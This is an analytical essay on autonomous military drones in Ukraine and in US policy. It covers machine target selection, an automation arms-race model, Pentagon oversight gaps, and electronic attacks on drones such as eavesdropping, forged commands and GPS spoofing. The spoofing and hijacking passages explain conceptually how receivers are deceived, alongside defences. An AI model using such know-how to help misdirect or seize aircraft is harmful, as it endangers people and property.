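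Bondar's evidence that the drones choose their own targets is their computer, software that reportedly recognises objects in camera images, and their behaviour. In May 2025, seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked. But V2Us intercepted in June and July still had modems, so an operator may have redirected the seven. Bondar also suggests that markings on the wings let the drones recognise each other and fly as a swarm, but says this is an inference.

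Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* questions how well such software can tell targets apart. Recognising a tank or a howitzer is quite achievable, because little else looks like one. But both armies also drive civilian cars to the front, and a camera can hardly identify those as military unless it sees soldiers get in.

A strike that killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 provides stronger evidence, though of a more limited kind of choice. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation, reports that Ukrainian experts examined wreckage from the drones, a cheap type called Molniya. They found cameras and Nvidia computers but no antennas for contact with an operator. One computer was unencrypted, so the experts could see its stored pictures of the terrain and examine its code. They said the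 code showed what kinds of target the software was trained to attack.

The experts believe an operator chose the petrol station before launch and the software then chose the final target there, perhaps a propane tank. They have more evidence than a missing part, but it comes from one side in the war, and the journalists saw two other drones, not the one that killed the three people. Fedorov said in July that Ukrainian forces had also used a drone, in occupied Crimea, that chose its own targets without a radio link. McAuliffe notes that Ukraine has not mass-produced that drone and that Ukrainian rules still require a person to verify targets.

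### Cables, relays and better radios

Controlling a drone through fibre-optic cable defeats jamming and keeps a human operator. The drone unrolls a thin glass fibre from a spool as it flies. Video and commands travel through the fibre as light, so an enemy has no radio signal to jam or forge. Vivdych (2026) reports in *20% to 70%* that fibre-optic drones make up 70% of the drones used by Ukraine's National Guard, up from about a fifth. Units would be unlikely to accept a trailing cable if their radios worked, so the growing use of fibre-optic drones is good evidence that radio links are unreliable. It also counts against the idea that autonomy is the only remedy.

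The price of good fibre-optic cable has risen from about $4 to nearly $30 a kilometre, according to UA.News' *Russia Has Gained an Edge Over Ukraine in Fiber-Optic Cable Procurement*, which cites the Financial Times. Enough cable for a 30 km flight can cost almost $1,000, which may be more than the rest of the drone. Analysts at a Chinese investment bank expect drone makers to need 146 million km of fibre in 2026. That is about 22 km for each of the 6.5 million FPV drones that Ukraine and Russia plan to build, so the forecast looks high unless nearly all of them use cable.

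A spool also adds weight, which leaves less for explosives and batteries, and the fibre can snag or break. Fibre suits a drone that flies 20 km better than one that flies 200 km, and it would be useless on a Reaper. Each drone still needs its own pilot, so fibre does not help an army that is short of operators.

A second drone high above the battlefield can relay signals between the pilot and an attacking drone that is far away or behind a ridge. But a jammer beside the target interferes with the attacking drone's receiver, whichever route the commands take.

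Better radios help against jamming. The American company Skydio sent Ukraine drones that used fixed frequencies, and Russian jammers defeated them. After more than 30 visits to Ukraine, Skydio's engineers produced a model that CSIS says can resist jamming and navigate without GPS. Enemy engineers can adapt too, so such an advantage may not last. Some manufacturers are turning to Starlink, a satellite internet service whose terminals cost about $300, but satellite links can also fail. Euronews' *Ukraine improves jet-powered drone interception rates, but Starlink disruptions threaten progress* (October 2026) reported that Starlink problems were endangering Ukraine's gains in shooting down fast Russian drones.

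Sceptics also point out that autonomous drones remain rare. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI functions, about 0.5% of the nearly two million it ordered that year. Breaking Defense reported an estimate that Ukraine wanted to raise the share to at least half in 2025. McAuliffe says there are no reliable counts, but that reports still suggest autonomous drones are a small share of the millions used so far.

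How common autonomy is depends on whether people count machine guidance or only machine choice of targets. NORDA Dynamics alone had supplied more than 50,000 guidance modules by the end of 2025, and Trench Art, a newsletter on the war, describes machine guidance as widespread on Ukrainian FPV drones since 2025 and on longer-range ones since 2026. Bondar reports that every mass-produced version of Russia's Molniya has basic guidance software by default, and that Russia launched about 2,200 of one version in September 2025. Machine choice of targets appears to be much rarer. Even 50 V2Us a day would be only about half a percent of the nearly 10,000 FPV drones a day that Russia plans to build in 2026. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* similarly noted that drones with machine guidance still generally needed an operator to identify the target.

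The reliability of links also depends on the enemy. Remotely controlled American Reapers hit hundreds of targets in the war with Iran, although some crashed after losing contact. A war with China would probably be harder. The defence analyst Andrew Metrick warned that "our communications are going to break and fail" in places (Losey, 2023, *Military must train to fight when communications break down*).

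### What a drone without a link gives up

If a drone has no receiver, an enemy cannot stop or seize it in flight by jamming or forging radio commands, though false navigation signals may still mislead it. But without a radio link, the operator also cannot recall the drone or take a last look at the target.

During a NORDA test, the pilot Janusz let the software dive the drone at a moving car, then took back control just before impact and steered away. He could do that because his link held, but when Lipa's Bumblebee lost contact, nobody could have called off its attack.

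But a drone that can finish an attack without its link may still have one. In the following example, pilots mark targets for 1,000 attacks and jamming cuts the link in 700 of them. In 2% of all attacks, the target turns out to be wrong after the pilot has marked it, perhaps because a school bus has pulled up. For simplicity, every completed attack hits, and a pilot with a working link always notices the mistake.

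| Design of the drone | Hits on the right target | Hits on the wrong target |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks off when the link fails | 294 | 0 |
| Finishes the attack when the link fails | 980 | 14 |
| Has no link after the pilot marks the target | 980 | 20 |

Finishing the attack when the link fails produces 686 more good hits and 14 more bad ones. A commander might accept that against tanks in open country but refuse it in a town, where the share of bad hits could be far above 2%. Removing the link adds no good hits and causes six more mistakes, but it prevents an intruder who might take over the drone from doing so. It also makes the aircraft lighter and cheaper, and the drone no longer reveals itself by transmitting. If the enemy jams every attack, the operator cannot use the link to stop a mistaken one, so a drone that finishes the attack when its link fails gives the same result as a drone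 with no link.

A compromise would be a receiver that accepts only a coded order to cancel. An intruder who forged that order could stop the drone but not steer it. Jamming could still block a genuine cancellation, and the operator would no longer see through the drone's camera, so somebody else would have to notice the school bus. At Borysivka, for example, a second drone was filming the attack, so Lipa's side might have noticed an arriving civilian in time, but it had no way to send the Bumblebee an order to cancel.

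## Competition between states and the pressure to automate

The fifth premise is that rivals will automate regardless of what one's own side does. A general who expects to fight an enemy with autonomous drones may buy them too, even if he suspects that the software makes worse decisions than a crew and dislikes sending out drones that nobody can recall.

### The automation game

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, makes the premise easier to examine. In the simplest game, two states, A and B, each decide once whether to keep or replace their operators. Each state wants the highest possible score. The scores below are invented, with A's listed first.

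| | B holds back | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A automates | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

State A scores higher by automating, whatever state B does. If B holds back, A scores 4 by automating and 3 by holding back. If B automates, A scores 2 by automating and 1 by holding back. B is in the same position, so both automate and score 2, although each would have scored 3 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

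This result depends on automating alone scoring 4. If the machines are unreliable, or an enemy can hijack them, it might score only 2. Each state then does better to hold back as long as the other does, so restraint is stable. It is also fragile, because if A expects B to automate, A still does better to automate too, scoring 2 instead of 1. If A thinks B will hold back with probability q, holding back scores an average of 3q + (1 − q), or 1 + 2q. Automating scores 2 whatever B does, so A should hold back only if q is above one half. If automating alone scores 2.5, q must be above two-thirds. If it scores 3 or more, A has no reason to hold back, however much it trusts B.

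Governments have to act on estimates of how well the machines work. If automating alone scores 4 when they work and 0 when they fail, it beats shared restraint, which scores 3, only if the chance that they work is above 75%. A government that puts the chance at 90% expects to score 3.6 and goes ahead, even if the true chance is 60% and its true expected score is 2.4. Its overconfidence can start a race, because its rival will probably respond by automating too.

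The flaws could also be bad enough to make holding back the best choice whatever the rival does. Suppose a state that automates alone scores 2, but two automated forces hijack each other's drones or accidentally start a flash war, and both score 0. A state that holds back then scores 3 instead of 2 against a restrained rival, and 1 instead of 0 against an automated one. So the premise about rivals cannot make up for a lack of evidence that the machines work.

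Pete Hegseth, the American defence secretary, said in January 2026 that military AI would be a race in which the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment", according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, a story from NPR. In the table, this means preferring a flawed 2 to a 1. This is reasonable if the rival has already automated, but it doesn't show that automating first is better than shared restraint.

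Real states also choose repeatedly and separately for each job, so the scores may favour automation in missile defence but restraint in choosing bombing targets.

### Rivals in American policy

The most direct statement of the pressure to automate is in the Pentagon's doctrine on how American forces pick targets, which the department revised in April 2026 without telling the public. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, the new text warns that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' advances in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It also describes systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them. A Pentagon official replied that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. This does not contradict the doctrine, which is describing the future.

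President Trump made a similar argument in June in NSPM-11, the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026). He wrote that earlier administrations had slowed adoption with bureaucracy while competitors kept deploying AI and autonomous technology. He ordered agencies to find missions where AI would help, remove unnecessary barriers, and give national security staff the most advanced commercial models without delay. The stated goal is "a decisive and enduring AI advantage". Only one side can have such an advantage, so Trump was aiming for the 4 in the table. A rival who reads the memorandum has little reason to expect American restraint.

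On 29 June, Hegseth created an office in the Department of War, the administration's name for the Department of Defense, to run most of the military's drone programmes. His order, *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026), gave the reason that adversaries together produce millions of uncrewed systems a year while the United States has been slow to field them. Enemy production is a good reason to buy drones, but it does much less to justify removing their operators, since most of the drones in Ukraine, on both sides, still have a human pilot.

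The office's director decides when drones are ready for mass production, sets their safety standards and can stop a system from reaching the troops. Hegseth also wrote that "speed of execution is paramount". A single official who can halt a bad programme may be more effective than several who can only object to it. But the director has to both deliver drones quickly and judge whether they are safe.

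If the prisoner's dilemma is the right model, a state automates whatever its rival does, so pointing to the rival is an odd way to justify automation. The rival's behavior matters in the other version of the game, where automating alone scores 2 and restraint is worthwhile if the rival can be trusted. Officials who say that enemy advances may force them to automate imply, perhaps unintentionally, that they might otherwise hold back.

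NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to revise Directive 3000.09. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, worried that taking people out of decisions to kill would make it easier to go to war. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the directive's 2023 version at the Pentagon, was less concerned because he trusted the military to want reliable weapons. No revised directive seems to have become public by early December, so the 2023 version is the latest that outsiders can read. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued the new text quietly, as it did with the targeting doctrine.

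### Project Agincourt

On 30 September Hegseth announced Project Agincourt, a one-year effort to set up an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star general or admiral. He named it after the battle of 1415 in which English longbowmen beat a larger French army. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, points out that France went on to win the war. The project's leaders set these dates in a memo of 30 November:

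- by 4 December 2026, send guidance to the forces and tell the services to create careers in robotics
- by 31 December, talk to Congress about the command's powers, including the power to buy equipment
- by 7 January 2027, nominate a commander
- by 1 October 2027, have the command working at a basic level

If Congress does not legislate, Hegseth can reportedly delegate powers he already has. Lawyers and reporters disagree about how much he needs Congress. Vincent writes that a new command of this kind requires legislation, but National Law Review says the president can create the command himself and notify Congress within 60 days, as Trump did with Space Command in 2019. Even then, the Senate would have to confirm the commander, and its buying powers might require a new law.

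The Senate Armed Services Committee had already proposed its own version in June, also under a four-star officer (Novelly, 2026, *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*). That command would have its own budget line, career fields and authority to run operational tests, but less power to buy equipment than Hegseth wants. Both proposals are based on the view that the United States needs more autonomous weapons, but they differ over who controls the money. Support in the House looks weaker. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reported in December that the plan might not have enough backing to get into the annual defence policy bill.

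The money is also in doubt. *В США затеяли перестройку военных сил*, on the Russian news site Newsinfo.ru, reports that the $54.6 billion request depends on a special budget bill. That is about 16% of the $350 billion Trump wanted for defence in the bill. In November the chairman of the House Armed Services Committee said a bill of that size "is not going to happen", though one with about $100 billion for defence might pass, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Says $350 Billion Defense Reconciliation Bill ‘Not Going To Happen’*. If every item shrank in proportion, the drone effort would get less than $16 billion. Senate appropriators have moved nearly $69 billion of the $350 billion into the regular defence bill, according to Defense Daily's *Rogers Won’t Seek Waiver To Retain Top GOP Spot On HASC*, which could protect the drone effort's funding if that sum includes it.

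A government that believed it had to automate no matter what would presumably not let the funding depend on a bill that might fail. Rivalry between states explains why the White House, the Pentagon and the Senate committee want roughly the same thing, but it explains much less about how fast they will get it.

### What is known about Russia and China

The best evidence for the premise comes from Russia. The V2U drones without modems, and the Molniya drones that hit the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, suggest that Russian forces already let software make some final targeting decisions. The Russian government has also resisted new rules. In December 2024, 166 countries voted for a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, and only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against it.

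China's position is less clear. Its 2019 defence white paper described "intelligent warfare" as on the horizon, and in September 2025 it paraded uncrewed jets, submarines and ground vehicles through Beijing, though the parade did not show whether people or software would choose their targets. In 2018 China told other governments at the UN that it favoured a ban on using fully autonomous weapons. But its definition covered only weapons with several extreme features, one of which was that nobody could stop them once they had started, so the ban would not apply to a weapon that people could switch off.

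Trump claimed in NSPM-11 that competitors use these technologies "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". The Russian wreckage gives his claim some support, but there is no comparable evidence about China, which has not fought a war with such weapons.

Secrecy can drive the competition as much as the weapons themselves do. In the version of the game where restraint is possible, an American government that put the chance of Chinese restraint at 40% would automate, even if China meant to hold back. Chinese officials are similarly uncertain about American intentions. They might find the Pentagon's assurance that a human is always in the loop somewhat reassuring, then learn from a news report that American doctrine anticipates fully autonomous systems.

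### Organisations and pilots

*War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, argues that deciding to automate is only a small part of the work, though it is the only part the table includes. Commercial AI does well where companies have plenty of data, many chances to train their systems, and laws that make everyone's behaviour fairly predictable. War involves rare events, poor information and an enemy who tries to be unpredictable.

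The article separates substitutes, which replace a job, from complements, which make the replacement useful. A car replaces a horse, but it needs roads, petrol stations and mechanics. An autonomous force needs people to collect data, update software and decide which units can use which radio frequencies. Project Agincourt fits this account fairly well because much of it consists of new offices, standards and careers.

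The article's main example is the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for an automated shield against Soviet missiles. David Parnas, a computer scientist, resigned from an advisory panel on its software. He argued that programmers would have to make assumptions about enemy missiles and decoys, which the enemy could change on the day of battle, and that nobody could test the system realistically before using it. He wrote that military software becomes reliable because people fix it in the field, as programmers did when they flew to navy ships by helicopter. A missile war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for such fixes.

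The war in Ukraine is a partial answer to this objection. Over years of fighting, both sides have had huge numbers of real attacks to learn from, and engineers can change a drone between attacks, which is the kind of repair in the field that Parnas thought necessary. But the experience may not carry over to a war over Taiwan, where the opening days could matter most and neither side would have used its software against the other's before. A government that judges its machines by peacetime tests or by another country's war may well overestimate the score for automating alone.

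Armed services may also resist automation for reasons of their own. In 2013 the US Navy's X-47B, an uncrewed jet, landed on an aircraft carrier by itself. Three years later the Pentagon changed its planned successor from a surveillance and strike aircraft to an aerial tanker, the MQ-25. Critics attributed the change to naval aviators protecting crewed jets, but the Navy also needed tankers because its fighters were spending many of their flights refuelling each other. Also in 2013, the Pentagon introduced a medal for drone operators and others who fight from a distance, then cancelled it two months later after veterans objected that it ranked above the Bronze Star.

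The services still protect their own programmes. Hegseth's order of 29 June left out existing major programmes, so the services kept the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, the MQ-25 and the Navy's large Triton surveillance drone, Newsinfo.ru reports. Mark Cancian of CSIS told the site's readers to expect friction over the new command, because a "drone" can be a $500 quadcopter or a $150 million aircraft.

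Resistance inside a service can give way when budgets are at stake. The day after Hegseth's announcement, the acting Army secretary ordered an autonomous systems command for the Army and faster work on autonomous artillery, combat vehicles and equipment for clearing obstacles, according to the National Law Review. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that all the services are to set up their own branches of the new command. A service that holds back may lose funding to one that doesn't, so the Army and the Air Force could end up in a version of the automation game with each other, whatever China does.

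### Could states agree to hold back?

Restraint can survive even in the prisoner's dilemma if the states play repeatedly and can catch each other cheating. Suppose each state scores 3 a year while both hold back. A state that secretly automates scores 4 a year until the other notices, and 2 a year after that. If each government values every year at 90% of the year before, cheating raises its total discounted score only if it stays secret for at least seven years. If governments are more impatient and use 70%, two years of secrecy are enough.

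Inspectors could probably find a new type of missile within a few years, but autonomy is much easier to hide because it may only be software. Two drones of the same model, such as Anduril's Altius, could differ only in whether a person has to approve each attack, and an army could change that in an afternoon after the inspectors left.

The 2026 UN talks in Geneva ended without binding limits and did not get to the question of inspection. The talks take place under a 1980 treaty on conventional weapons whose members decide by consensus, so one objection can block a rule. If each of 120 countries independently had a 99% chance of accepting a text, the chance that all would accept it would be 0.99¹²⁰, or about 30%.

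Narrow agreements may be easier to reach than broad ones. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither promised inspections, but a state that let software launch its nuclear missiles would risk destroying itself through a mistake, so it would have little to gain from cheating. This reasoning does not apply to small attack drones, because their mistakes mostly kill other people rather than endanger the state that uses them.

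### Do the safeguards keep pace?

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) looked at the Pentagon's safeguards in GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026. The Pentagon has six tenets for responsible AI, which it set out in a 2021 memo. They cover matters such as oversight, testing and monitoring, and they are guidance, not rules. GAO surveyed one official from each of ten AI projects, including tools that identify targets. As KJZZ reports:

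- six said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations
- four said the project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets
- three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously once it was in use

Most of the projects had taken at least first steps towards following the tenets, and some were at an early stage. The six reports of risk may be good news, since those teams had looked for risks. It is more worrying that three officials did not know about monitoring, because a system without monitoring cannot meet NSPM-11's requirement that military AI be controllable.

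GAO's ten projects cannot represent all 378 uses of AI that the Pentagon reported in February 2026, because GAO drew them from selected parts of the department. Even if the ten had been chosen at random, three "don't know" answers would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that the division for responsible AI had filled three of its ten posts by February, leaving one person for every 126 uses of AI. The projects' own teams do most of the checking, however. In April, 29 of the 64 efforts in the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI were still incomplete. A council where officials were meant to share solutions did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and address the staff shortage,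 but had not acted on them by 22 October, only eight days after the report came out.

A government needs testing to find out whether its weapons have a 90% or a 60% chance of working. If it cuts testing to win the race, it may never learn that it would have been better off holding back. Weapons with unfinished safeguards are not necessarily unsafe, though, and speed may be worth some risk to a country that has really fallen behind.

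The Senate committee that wants a robotics command also wants firmer rules. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft that would write the existing reviews into law, create a record of failures and near misses, and forbid AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. The Pentagon's operational test office would have to check that the weapons work against enemies who adapt, although the administration had asked Congress to cut that office's budget by two-thirds. The draft would require a way for people to intervene in an attack or end it. A drone with no receiver could hardly meet that requirement once in the air, so American forces might have to do without a weapon like the V2U or keep a link that an enemy can attack.

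## Hijacking through radio links, navigation signals and sensors

Officials and journalists often call any electronic attack on a drone "hacking" or "hijacking", but these attacks have different effects. Jamming a drone's link stops its operator from steering it but does not let the enemy steer it. Eavesdropping lets the enemy read what the drone sends without changing what it does. Deception feeds the drone false information, so that it does something its commander did not want.

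Deception can turn into hijacking by degrees. A false navigation signal that makes a drone lose its way is deception, but it becomes hijacking if the enemy can use the same signal to bring the drone down on his own airfield. The test of a claimed hijacking is therefore whether the enemy could have chosen a different result.

### Watching the video without flying the aircraft

In December 2008 American troops in Iraq captured a Shiite militant whose laptop held recorded video from Predator drones. According to press reports a year later, relayed in IEEE Spectrum's *Iraqi Militants Tap Into UAV Video Feeds Using $25.95 COTS Software*, the drones sent their video over an unprotected link, and cheap commercial software could capture it. Lawrence Journal-World's *Insurgents intercepted drone spy video feeds* reports that a senior defence official said there was no evidence that the militants could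 jam the drones or take control of them. Eavesdropping on the video was still useful to the militants, because someone who saw his own house in it would know when to leave.

Encryption prevents this by scrambling a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. But every ground receiver then needs the key, including those of troops who move around and share video with allies. IPVM's *Hacking Military Video Surveillance Feeds* (2009), a comment from the video surveillance trade, argues that these practical difficulties explain the lack of encryption better than incompetence does. Bellingcat's *Has Iran Been Hacking U.S. Drones?* (2019) estimates that encrypting the whole Predator and Reaper fleet took until 2014, more than five years after the laptop was found.

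Later claims of hijacking often rest on similar evidence. Bellingcat quotes an Iranian general who said his forces had taken control of seven or eight American drones over Syria and Iraq. The footage Iran published seemed to show a surveillance feed, a crash-landing and an airstrike on the wreck, but an eavesdropper could have recorded the feed without controlling the drone. News.ru, a Russian news site, reported that a Russian operator had broken into a Ukrainian drone's control system, but the war correspondent it quoted described only a soldier viewing the drone's camera feed.

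### How a drone can check its orders

To reject false commands, a drone needs authentication, a way to check who sent each command. The pilot's radio combines each command with a secret key to compute a short code, called a tag, and sends the tag with the command. The drone holds the same key, repeats the calculation, and ignores the command unless the tags match. Each command also includes a counter, so the drone can reject a genuine "turn left" that an intruder has recorded and replayed.

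The tag can be short. A 32-bit tag has about 4.3 billion possible values, so an intruder sending 50 random guesses a second would need 2.7 years on average to find the right one. However, adding the tag to a 16-byte command makes it 25% longer. At the same transmitter power and command rate, each bit then gets less energy, and the range in open air falls by about 11%.

Many cheap drones lack this protection because their radios were designed for hobbyists, who wanted long range and short delays and did not expect attacks. Wesson and Humphreys (2013), engineers at the University of Texas, were already calling for technical measures to secure the signals that guide civil drones. For an army, managing the keys is probably a bigger burden than the lost range. A unit that uses thousands of drones a month has to load a matching key into each drone and its controller. If all the drones share one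 key, an enemy who extracts it from a single wreck can command the rest, but if each has its own, a drone given the wrong key by mistake will not respond to its pilot.

A digital signature solves part of this problem. The commander signs an order with a private key, and the drone holds only a public key, which can check signatures but cannot create them. An enemy who recovers a wreck therefore finds nothing in it that can be used to forge an order. A common type of signature is 64 bytes long, four times the length of the command in the example, which is a lot to add 50 times a second on a weak link. But an order to cancel an attack needs to be sent only once or a few times, so a signature would suit a drone that accepts no other order in flight.

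None of this stops jamming. IEEE Spectrum reports that the Ghost Dragon, an Estonian reconnaissance drone, constantly looks for clear frequencies and can switch among six radio bands to avoid jamming.

### Claimed takeovers

A takeover through the control link is possible in principle, and companies sell equipment for it. D-Fend Solutions (2021) announced that, during an exercise at Oslo's main airport, its system took over a fast-moving drone within two seconds, flew it along a chosen path, and landed it in a safe zone. This is the seller's own account, and it concerns a single drone using a radio protocol that the company described as popular. A military drone with authenticated commands would be much harder to take over.

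No independently confirmed takeover of a military drone through its control link seems to have become public in 2025 or 2026, though an army that managed one would have good reason to keep it secret. But on 16 November 2026 the navy of Iran's Revolutionary Guards said it had disrupted the controls of an American MQM-170 near the Strait of Hormuz, taken over its flight guidance and landed it intact, according to Naval Today's *Iran claims capture of US MQM-170 drone near Strait of Hormuz* (2026). The navy said this was its fourth intact MQM-170 and the eighth intact drone that Iranian air defences had captured in the area.

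The manufacturer describes the MQM-170 as a low-cost aerial target, so even a genuine takeover would be weak evidence that better-protected aircraft can be hijacked. A drone that loses its link may glide down by itself, so finding one intact on the ground does not prove a takeover. Ukrinform's *Ukrainian soldiers neutralize Russian Molniya-2 drone using electronic warfare systems* reports that the soldiers recovered the drone after electronic warfare made it lose control, and nothing in the soldiers' description suggests that they flew it.

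American denials are also hard to check. In September the Guards said they had used electronic warfare to trap an American underwater drone. A spokesman for US Central Command called this "clearly desperate" and said every American uncrewed system in the region was accounted for. The Tribune's *Clearly desperate*, which reports his denial, also states that the vehicle was later confirmed to be an American military Kingfish, but does not say who confirmed it.

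### How a receiver finds its position

An intruder who cannot forge commands may still be able to mislead the drone about where it is. Satellites of the American Global Positioning System (GPS) constantly broadcast their own positions and the time. A receiver measures how long each signal took to arrive, about 0.07 seconds from a satellite 20,000 km up, and multiplies by the speed of light, c, to get a distance. Its own clock is slightly wrong, by an unknown amount b, so for each satellite

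measured distance = true distance + c × b.

The receiver must solve for four unknowns, its three coordinates and b, so it needs signals from at least four satellites. Timing has to be precise, because an error of a millionth of a second changes a measured distance by 300 metres.

Someone who imitates satellite navigation signals can choose their timing, and therefore the position that the receiver computes. Civil GPS signals are unencrypted and carry no proof of origin, as WNCG's *Todd Humphreys' Radionavigation Lab Demonstrates First Successful 'Spoofing' of UAVs* (2012) notes. They are also weak, reaching the receiver at only about 10⁻¹⁶ watts. The signal from a one-watt transmitter 10 km away, with a clear line of sight, would be about 20,000 times stronger, and an unprotected receiver tends to follow the stronger signal.

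The autopilot then steers the drone where the intruder wants. It compares the reported position with the planned one and changes course to remove the difference. If the false signal puts the drone 5 km east of its true position, the autopilot flies west, and the drone ends up 5 km west of its route.

### The Texas experiments

In June 2012 a team led by Todd Humphreys at the University of Texas showed that false navigation signals can misdirect a real aircraft. Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys describe in *Drone Hack* how a signal sent from half a mile away made a small helicopter drone's receiver indicate that the drone was rising straight up. The autopilot responded by making the drone drop. In one demonstration, a safety pilot with a separate radio control saved the aircraft a few feet above the ground, according to UAS Vision's *Small UAS Vulnerable to Hi-Jacking*.

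The project cost about $100,000, mostly for the drone and a hired pilot, while the spoofing equipment cost only about $2,000, according to The Daily Texan's *UT research team developed software to hack into GPS-enabled devices* (2012). The equipment figure excludes the years of research behind it.

The university called this the first unequivocal demonstration that someone can commandeer a drone by spoofing GPS, but it supports a narrower conclusion about military drones. The drone was unprotected and the conditions were ideal, according to *Adaptive Flight And University Of Texas Carry Out GPS Spoofing Tests* (Unmanned Systems Technology, 2012). The team owned the aircraft and knew where it was, and nobody was trying to keep it on course. Making a drone drop also takes less control than landing it undamaged at a chosen place. An intruder first has to capture the receiver and then control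 the aircraft through it, the two steps named in the title of the team's later analysis, *Unmanned Aircraft Capture and Control Via GPS Spoofing* (Kerns, Shepard and colleagues, 2014).

### The stealth drone that landed in Iran

Humphreys' team had in mind Iran's capture of an RQ-170 Sentinel, a secret American stealth drone, in December 2011. The drone had been flying from Afghanistan and was captured with little visible damage. An Iranian engineer, speaking anonymously, told The Christian Science Monitor (*Did Iran hijack the 'beast'?*) that Iran had overpowered the drone's GPS signal with its own, so that the drone landed as if it had reached home.

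Experts the newspaper consulted counted at least three major technical hurdles, and probably many more. The Aviationist's *Infographic* (2011) found that the story did not fit the drone's lost-link routine, which did not include landing by itself at its home base. The American military's encrypted signals should also have been very hard to forge. An intruder might have jammed them, hoping the drone would fall back on civil signals, but it is not public whether the RQ-170 would have done so. A senior American official told Fox News that the claim was "ludicrous".

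Researchers in Humphreys' field were less dismissive of Iran's account. WIRED's *Iran's Alleged Drone Hack* (2011), for which the magazine interviewed him, described spoofing as possible but far harder than Iran made it sound. The Iran Primer's *Can Iran Replicate U.S. Drones?* notes that Washington has never confirmed whether the drone malfunctioned or Iran brought it down. The Texas tests made one part of Iran's account more believable, but they did not involve a military receiver or a landing of the kind Iran described, so the case remains unproven.

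### Spoofing on a large scale

By 2026 spoofing had become routine in Europe. Defense News' *How Russia is turning Ukraine’s drones against NATO* (2026) reported that Lithuania counted 36 Russian spoofing transmitters in May, up from three at the start of 2025, with a reach of 450 km. Several Ukrainian attack drones flying along the Baltic coast towards Russian oil terminals near St Petersburg strayed into NATO countries. One hit a Latvian oil depot on 7 May, and a Romanian fighter shot another down over Estonia on 19 May. Militarnyi's *From the Baltic to the Black Sea* (2026) reported that the interference was still diverting Ukrainian drones on 4 November.

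The false signals give the drones a position much deeper inside Russia than their real one, so they turn west, according to a report in the British newspaper *The Telegraph* relayed by Estonia's public broadcaster, ERR. The transmitters also send dates that are wrong by years or decades, which can crash a drone's computer.

Ukraine's foreign minister says that Russia diverts the drones deliberately, but Russia denies steering them. The evidence for spoofing is good, because researchers from Poland and the United States traced the interference to two sites in Russia's Kaliningrad region, each next to a known electronic warfare unit. The evidence that Russia chooses where the drones end up is much weaker. A route along the coast passes so close to NATO airspace that a drone with an incorrect position reading could easily enter it unintentionally. Many of the stray drones may also be decoys,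 and The Independent's *How Ukraine and Russia’s drone war spread into Europe* describes decoys as more open to spoofing. Most of these cases are therefore better described as deception than as hijacking.

Ukraine does the same to Russian weapons. Its Lima system sends false coordinates that sometimes place everything around Kyiv in Lima, Peru. TechRadar's *No bullets, no interceptors* reports that the manufacturer claims Lima diverted more than 10,000 drones and 30 cruise missiles in the first three months of 2026, but that The New York Times could not confirm this. If Russia was still launching about 5,300 Shahed-type drones a month, as it did in October 2025, the claim would mean that Lima diverted more than 60% of them. That is possible, but the manufacturer sells the system and may be counting drones that missed for other reasons or that gunners also hit.

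Lima is cheap by the standards of air defence. Kyiv Post's *Kyiv Bets on Low-Cost EW 'Lima' to Spoof Russian Drones* gives a price of up to $68,000 per unit, so the 30 to 100 units that a large city needs would cost at most about $2 million to $6.8 million. Lima sometimes disrupts Ukraine's own drones, and it also affects civilian navigation. A taxi app gave one passenger a journey time of 12,276 minutes. Diverted weapons also come down with their explosives intact. A Ukrainian electronic warfare officer acknowledged in a Politico article relayed by the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN that a diverted weapon does more damage on the ground than the debris of one destroyed by interceptors.

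### Protecting navigation

Encrypted satellite signals are the most direct defence against forgery. Without the secret key, an intruder cannot produce the signal that a military receiver expects, but he can still jam the genuine signal, or try to record it and rebroadcast it with a delay. The receivers add expense, and a force also has to distribute, replace and protect the keys. It may not want to put keys in thousands of cheap drones that will end up as wreckage in enemy territory, or give them to every ally.

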